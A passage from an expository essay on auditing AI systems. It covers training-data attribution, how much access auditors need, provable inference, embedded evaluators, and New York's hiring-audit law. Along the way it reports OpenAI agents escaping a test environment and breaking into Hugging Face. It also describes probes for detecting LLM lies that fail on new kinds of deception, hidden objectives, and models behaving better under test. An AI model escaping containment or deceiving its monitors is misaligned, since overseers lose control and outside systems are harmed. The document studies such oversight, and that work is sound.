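The scores clearly contained information, since removing the same number of examples could make the model better or worse depending on which were chosen. But the repair was poor, because the model kept about nine-tenths of its fault. In another of the team's experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad advice (about 295 examples) produced the full effect, which suggests that a developer would have to find nearly all of the bad advice to repair the model. An ordinary classifier of harmful text may be more useful for that. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, such a classifier told them apart almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did.

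Repairing ordinary data has also had modest effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicted which behaviour a dataset would produce and used the predictions to decide what to filter out. In one test, fine-tuning on the unfiltered data raised a measure of misalignment by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the filtered data. Dropping half the data at random raised it by 0.21, so removing data can make misalignment worse.

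A model may also reproduce a fact after its apparent source has been removed from the training data. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the full Wikipedia text got roughly 660 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without the linking sentences still got roughly 400 of those right. Some of these correct answers may have been inferences from related text, or guesses based on clues such as the nationality of a surname. Somebody who asks a developer to delete a false claim about them should therefore ask for a test of the new model as well as proof of deletion.

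Removing a whole category of training data can have a far larger effect. Lee and colleagues continued training a model that had just begun to solve two-step arithmetic problems. When they removed a random eighth of the data, the model went on to solve 148 of 200 test problems. When they instead removed the same amount of worked examples, it solved none. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the skill. But the experiment shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour drastically without knowing which individual documents mattered.

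Quirke and colleagues had some success tracing behaviour to individual tokens. They used MAGIC to score the tokens in the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion weights by how much each contributed to the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then removed the top 10%. The model's loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random.

Each of these repairs needed a behavioural test to show whether it had worked. Amsterdam's reweighting nearly closed a gap in one set of applications, but the bias reversed in the next, so the test should use new cases. Tracing helps to choose which repair to try first, but the repair must still be tested. Tracing is most valuable for faults like the asthma rule, where the available tests have the same fault as the training data.

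### Larger trials and private searches

Attribution methods need to be tested on a model that people might really use, over its whole training run. A developer with open data could plant 20 false claims in the training text, each in a known set of 10 to 1,000 documents. Teams would name the sources they suspected and predict how the model would behave without them. The developer could then retrain the model eight times, leaving out the documents for a different random set of ten claims each time, so that each claim would be missing from about four runs. This would be expensive, but much cheaper than retraining separately for every claim. The test should also include word search, which has performed better than several attribution methods.

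The same project could also test whether tracing is necessary. Two groups of engineers would receive the faulty model and the same budget to repair it. Both could test its behaviour and search the data, but only one group would have attribution scores. If the groups did equally well on new tests, auditors could stop asking for attribution and spend the money on testing.

Researchers also need to find out how much auditors can learn without taking a copy of the data. A developer could run a search service on its own computers that gives auditors counts and short extracts with personal details removed. Researchers could test such a service on an open corpus, where they can give some auditors the whole collection and others only the service, then compare how many planted faults each group finds. They should also plant invented medical records and confidential recipes, and pay a third group to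 try to extract them through the service. Regulators would then know how many faults auditors miss when they have only the service, and how many secrets it leaks.

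## How much access does an auditor need?

Companies guard their models' weights and internal records as closely as their training data. They fear that an auditor with access to them could leak trade secrets or personal information. Many researchers reply that auditors who see only outputs will miss serious faults. Others think outputs are enough for most audits if the auditor can collect plenty of them.

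ProPublica and "Gender Shades" both exposed large gaps between groups without access to any product's internals. Diakopoulos treats black-box access as the minimum and thinks any further access should depend on the audit's purpose. For instance, an auditor needs the weights to test whether further training would undo a chatbot's safeguards.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues took a firmer position in their 2024 paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment that supports their position. Researchers gave an LLM a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. Only one team was limited to queries, so a difference in skill could also explain the result.

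The companies' fears have some basis too. Outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training text, train other models on its answers and get around its safeguards. But a company that sells a chatbot already runs these risks with every customer, so letting auditors send queries adds little risk. Sharing the weights is far riskier, because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

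At present, the company being audited usually decides how much access an auditor gets. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

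### What access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor gains from access compared with other resources. They automated each audit with a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. They then varied access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the probe). At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the intermediate calculations in the model's hidden layers, starting with the layers nearest the output.

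| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect lies | Four LLMs with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

They plotted the results as level curves, like contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of two resources that produce equally good audits. If a curve runs from few queries with full access to many queries with little access, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, and the slope shows how many more are needed. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access makes no difference.

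The fairness gap in the first task was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, the measure behind equal selection. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap depends entirely on outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. The result does not extend to gaps in false positive rates, because measuring those also requires true outcomes.

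In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose the most similar input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence, much as a lender might hide one applicant's refusal by reporting the approval of a very similar applicant. Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, seeing the score added 0.08 to the AUC, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept details of the input that later layers had lost. The average AUC still reached only about 0.69, so many probes with full access would still have missed a lot of cheating.

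For the third task, the LLMs had judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUCs:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could keep most of its model's internals private and still give the auditor nearly everything that helped. The benefit of layers relative to transcripts varied between models, though. Probes using only the text reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model could easily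 require too much or too little access to another.

With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The AUC for these lies was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance, and adding hidden layers to the probes made detection slightly worse. Training probes with hidden layers on more transcripts also tended to make them worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. An auditor with deep access and an excellent score on familiar lies could therefore be badly overconfident about detecting new ones.

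The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and synthetic data. Even the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, so we can infer little from the results about how much computing power an auditor of a commercial system would need. Goyal and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But their charts show the probes' best of 64 runs on the test set for each combination, which slightly overstates their performance.

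A more basic limitation is that the probes only read the models' internals, while auditors with the fullest access could also retrain a model, change its weights or look at its training data. The study is good evidence that auditors can measure some gaps from outputs, but it does not refute Casper and colleagues.

### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Instead of swapping individual answers, a dishonest lender could more simply keep a second, fairer model for the auditor. That model's scores and hidden layers would be consistent with its answers, so a probe that looks for mismatches would find nothing. Rigged tests are older than modern AI. Vadlamani and colleagues mention that in the 1990s the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of gaming Pendragon's CaffeineMark benchmark.

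An auditor can make such tricks harder by sending unannounced queries through ordinary customer accounts. The company can't give auditors special treatment if it can't tell who they are. This is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a lender that checks every applicant's identity. Sending many similar queries may also reveal the auditor.

The auditor can also compare several sources. Diakopoulos notes that data donated by real users give a more realistic picture than data from simulated users. Volunteers who send in their loan decisions may not be typical, since people the lender refused have more reason to take part. But the auditor can enter each volunteer's details into the lender's test interface and check whether the decisions match. A mismatch needs explaining even if the volunteers aren't typical, although the cause may be an innocent update to the model.

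Cryptographic proofs offer stronger evidence. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic and academic collaborators, describes a system called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties the provider to a particular set of weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given reply, without revealing the weights. If an auditor tests the committed model, customers can check their own replies against the same commitment.

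*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end processor proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and the customer's computer needs 17 to 21 seconds to check it. The overhead compared with running the model normally was about 72 times per processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

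Few providers would pay that much to prove every reply, but auditors need only a sample. If a provider had to prove one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after it had answered, its computing costs would rise by roughly 7% to 9%. If it used a different model for 1% of its replies, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution.

FlashProve is still a prototype. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation and reuses methods for keeping a customer's data private. One version ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time on Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, but with weaker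 guarantees. That comparison came out months before FlashProve, so the speed advantage may have shrunk.

Even a perfect proof shows only which model answered, not whether that model is safe or fair. The model may still behave better when it detects a test.

### Assessors inside the company

Some evaluators think that testing a finished model is too late, however much access they have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious harm inside the company before release, and the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but outsiders who have only a finished model cannot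 check how the company supervised an earlier one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

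OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Two of them published details of their pilots, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | Duration | What the assessor studies | What it can publish |
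|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people) | Four months | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, evaluation and internal use | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception, using a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Findings on released models only, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |

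Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because outsiders cannot test those models themselves.

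OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. A second round with broader access may follow in early 2027.

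### Sending the questions to the data

Just as a company can offer a search service for its training data, it can run an auditor's query or program on its other records, using its own computers, and release only the results. Amsterdam did something similar when it reran parts of its welfare analysis for journalists.

An auditor who is given only totals can still uncover individual records by combining them. Suppose only one of a lender's 330 borrowers is over 70. If the lender reports how many borrowers defaulted, and then how many defaulted excluding anyone over 70, the difference reveals whether that person defaulted. The lender can refuse to answer questions about very small groups or add a small amount of random noise to each answer. Either precaution makes it harder to study small groups, which often worry auditors most.

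The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the program on the real data. The auditor can check this by asking for figures that other records can confirm, such as the number of loans in the company's published accounts. The company could also commit to the dataset before it sees the questions, as a provider does with its weights in FlashProve, so that it can't quietly remove awkward records later.

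### The cost to independence

Auditors who want deep access usually have to accept the company's conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its October announcement allowed redactions only in narrow categories.

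METR disclosed all of this and published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is far better than redacting evidence without saying so. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. Because readers can't see that evidence, they have to trust METR's interpretation.

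Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

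The objection about authority seems the strongest. Better disclosure rules could reduce the problem of social ties, but an assessor the company can dismiss has less freedom than a bank examiner backed by law. Still, it goes too far to say METR is no meaningful check, because a report that prominently states how much the company withheld lets outsiders press the company about it.

Commercial ties raise a different problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments introduce AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are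 no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

For now, the public probably needs independent outsiders as well as embedded assessors. Outsiders can measure how often a lender approves each group without seeing a model's hidden layers, but they need enough queries and protection from being blocked.

### Measuring the value and cost of access

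Larger studies should use commercial-scale models with known faults, including different kinds of deception, and give auditing teams different levels of access. These should go beyond hidden layers to include the weights, training data, internal documents and interviews with staff. Researchers would record how many faults each team found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. They would need about 90 faults at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share found. They would also need several teams per level, so that one unusually skilled team could not determine the result.

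Some of the faults should be of a kind the teams have never practised on, because the lie detectors did badly on new lies. In other cases, the researchers should secretly replace the model with a better-behaved one to test whether unannounced queries or comparisons with donated data reveal the switch.

The same studies could test the companies' objections. At each level of access, a separate team would try to copy the model or recover personal records, to see how much risk each additional level brings. Researchers could also measure how much redactions affect experts' judgments by giving one panel an assessor's full evidence and another the redacted version. If the panels often disagreed about how dangerous a system was, regulators would have good reason to demand that somebody outside the company see the full evidence.

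## Do audits change what companies and agencies do?

An auditor with enough access may find a serious fault, but the company still has to fix it. Diakopoulos points out that audits don't guarantee accountability. A regulator, a court or a campaign group has to understand and use the information an audit produces. Researchers can measure whether anyone does so and whether people are better off as a result.

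### Naming companies in public

The most encouraging evidence comes from a follow-up to "Gender Shades", the audit that found that commercial programs often misclassified darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament. It retested the three companies that the first audit had named (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

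| Company | Error rate for everyone | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| The three named in the first audit | Fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
| Amazon | 8.7% in August 2018 | 31.4% in August 2018 |
| Kairos | 6.6% in August 2018 | 22.5% in August 2018 |

None of the three named companies started with an error rate above 34.7% for darker-skinned women, so all three must have been at 17% or below by August 2018. Amazon's error rate was still close to the highest of their starting rates.

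Raji and Buolamwini did not test Amazon and Kairos before the first audit came out, so the comparison lacks a baseline. Every company may have been improving, with these two starting further behind. That is hard to believe of Amazon. To have improved as much as the named company that improved least, it would have had to start with an error rate of 49% for darker-skinned women, about the same as guessing. Kairos would have had to start at 40%, which is bad but possible. Being named probably made a difference, although three companies chosen for other reasons cannot show how large the difference usually is.

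The retest also used a benchmark the companies knew about, so they could have improved on its posed portraits of politicians without improving as much on their customers' pictures. A second, private set of photographs would have tested this.

### What New York's hiring audits calculate

New York City has tried to use a law to create similar publicity. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the software.

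*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, explains the required arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects or, if the software gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio, which must be at least 0.8 to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Auditors do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

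The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the software picks good candidates, or how it treats older or disabled people.

Using the median can also hide disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women are above the median. The women's impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for relying on measures that do not reflect how employers use the software.

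Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, and 12 of another 60 applicants who did not state their sex also advance. If all 60 were women, the true ratio would be 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold. That is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the published figures. The researchers conclude that, accounting for missing data, the audited tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule.

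The city's rules leave much else to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Why silence is impossible to interpret

Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents five months after the law took effect. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice for applicants.

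The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, so we can't conclude that 95% of employers broke it. Under the city's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a reference therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score 40% and the interview 60% does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights.

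An employer that has posted nothing may therefore be in any of these positions:

- it uses no such software;
- it has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not apply to its software;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has had an audit and is keeping the results to itself;
- it sends the notice to applicants by email or post;
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

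An employer that hasn't posted an audit may be breaking the law or acting legally. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell which is true. Their findings are consistent with a compliance rate for posting audits anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers used software covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Across the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That may be because most hiring software treats groups fairly equally, or because employers with low ratios don't publish them. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 has good reason not to publish, since doing so could invite a discrimination case. Losing that case could cost much more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which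 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Researchers also cannot easily follow the results over time. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports, and noticed that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.

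The law changed some employers' behaviour, though perhaps not as lawmakers intended. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the software before the city had taken action against anyone. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the software treated them, and no law requires those recruiters to be audited.

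New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city documented a record number of tools in March 2026, but the increase could mean either that agencies were using more tools or that they were reporting them more candidly.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarise the findings. Both articles come from firms with an interest in employers taking the law seriously. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers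 on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells Local Law 144 audits.

The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, mostly waited for complaints. To test this system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline and tried to complain about hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

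The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and access to the city's technology experts, but it used neither. It had also taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, so its review could not have found an employer that had posted nothing.

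The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because applicants rarely know whether a program has scored them, so few would know to complain. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included getting more technical help and handling complaints better. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

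Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 made hiring fairer or less fair. In the face classification audits, Raji and Buolamwini chose the products, ran the same test on all of them and later checked them again. Under the New York law, by contrast, employers decide whether they need an audit, and the city rarely checked the result.

### Audit duties and promises with dates

Several other governments have since adopted audit requirements or obtained promises from companies:

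| Duty or promise | Date | Who checks | Are accuracy, fairness and data included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually the developer | Yes, though with no set measure of fairness |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted in 2026 | An independent auditor, every year | The focus is on catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | The accord's named risks include none of them |

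The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet the data requirements of Article 10, keep technical records and state how accurate their systems are. In most cases, including hiring and credit scoring, developers will assess their own compliance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Their effects therefore can't be evaluated yet.

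US states have concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Illinois requires their developers to have an independent audit every year and publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its publisher, the Transparency Coalition, is an advocacy group that favours such audits and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

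As in New York, much depends on how the law defines its terms. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, as incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside a test. OpenAI therefore had no duty under that law to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the accord calls for: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models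 that break into computer systems. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to one group than another could pass such an audit without anyone checking for that difference.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced embedded assessors, so the accord may change little for them.

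### Who checks the auditors

The accord also does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that auditors must be accredited. But the gap is real, and some of her remedies, such as making auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start, would not obviously benefit her firm.

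ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A company can pay a certification firm to confirm that it meets the standard. A national accreditation body can in turn check the certification firm against ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for such firms, including competence and impartiality.

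This makes it harder for an incompetent firm to sell certificates, but the certificates assess management practices. The lender in the earlier example could have excellent procedures and a certificate from an accredited firm even if half of its system's flags were wrong. A customer who wants to know how accurate the system is also needs test results.

One new California law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors. Another creates a register and bans anyone who isn't on it from conducting or offering AI audits. How much these laws protect the public will depend on the standards, which the working groups have yet to write. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

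None of these measures stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but an auditor may still want the employer to hire it again the next year.

The best evidence on whether auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited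 then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show that payment alone made the difference. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model. But a second auditor could easily recalculate an impact ratio from the same hiring records, so New York could copy the whole scheme by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking one audit in ten.

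### Introducing audits in stages

To find out whether audits help the people concerned, a city could introduce them in stages. If it wanted to audit the hiring software of 600 employers, it would first decide which employers the rule covered, so that none could opt out, and then draw lots so that 200 started in each of three years. Researchers could compare the employers that had started with those still waiting.

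Researchers must measure the outcome separately from the audits, because employers still waiting for an audit would have no audit results. They could send all 600 employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name, starting before the first audits. Suppose employers treat the two applications differently in 10% of pairs, and the gap between groups is 4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2 points, researchers would need about 3,900 pairs for employers with audits and as many for those without. They would need more pairs if decisions by the same employer tend to be similar. Researchers could also see what happens when an employer abandons its software and goes back to recruiters.

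The city could learn which part of the policy works by dividing each year's employers into three groups. The first would receive their audit results privately, the second would have to publish them, and the third would have to publish them and face random rechecks. If private results worked as well as published ones, the city would have less reason to rely on publicity.

A similar trial could fill the gap in the "Gender Shades" evidence. Researchers could test 40 companies' products, publish the names and results of a random half, retest all 40 a year later on both the old pictures and new ones, and then publish the rest. They should privately warn every company at the start about any faults that could seriously hurt somebody in the meantime, even though the warnings would make the effect of publicity harder to detect.

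The EU has not randomised its dates, and the systems that come under the rules in 2027 differ from those that follow eight months later, so comparing the two groups would give weaker evidence. Researchers can still make a before-and-after comparison if they measure how European employers and lenders treat applicants before 2 December 2027.
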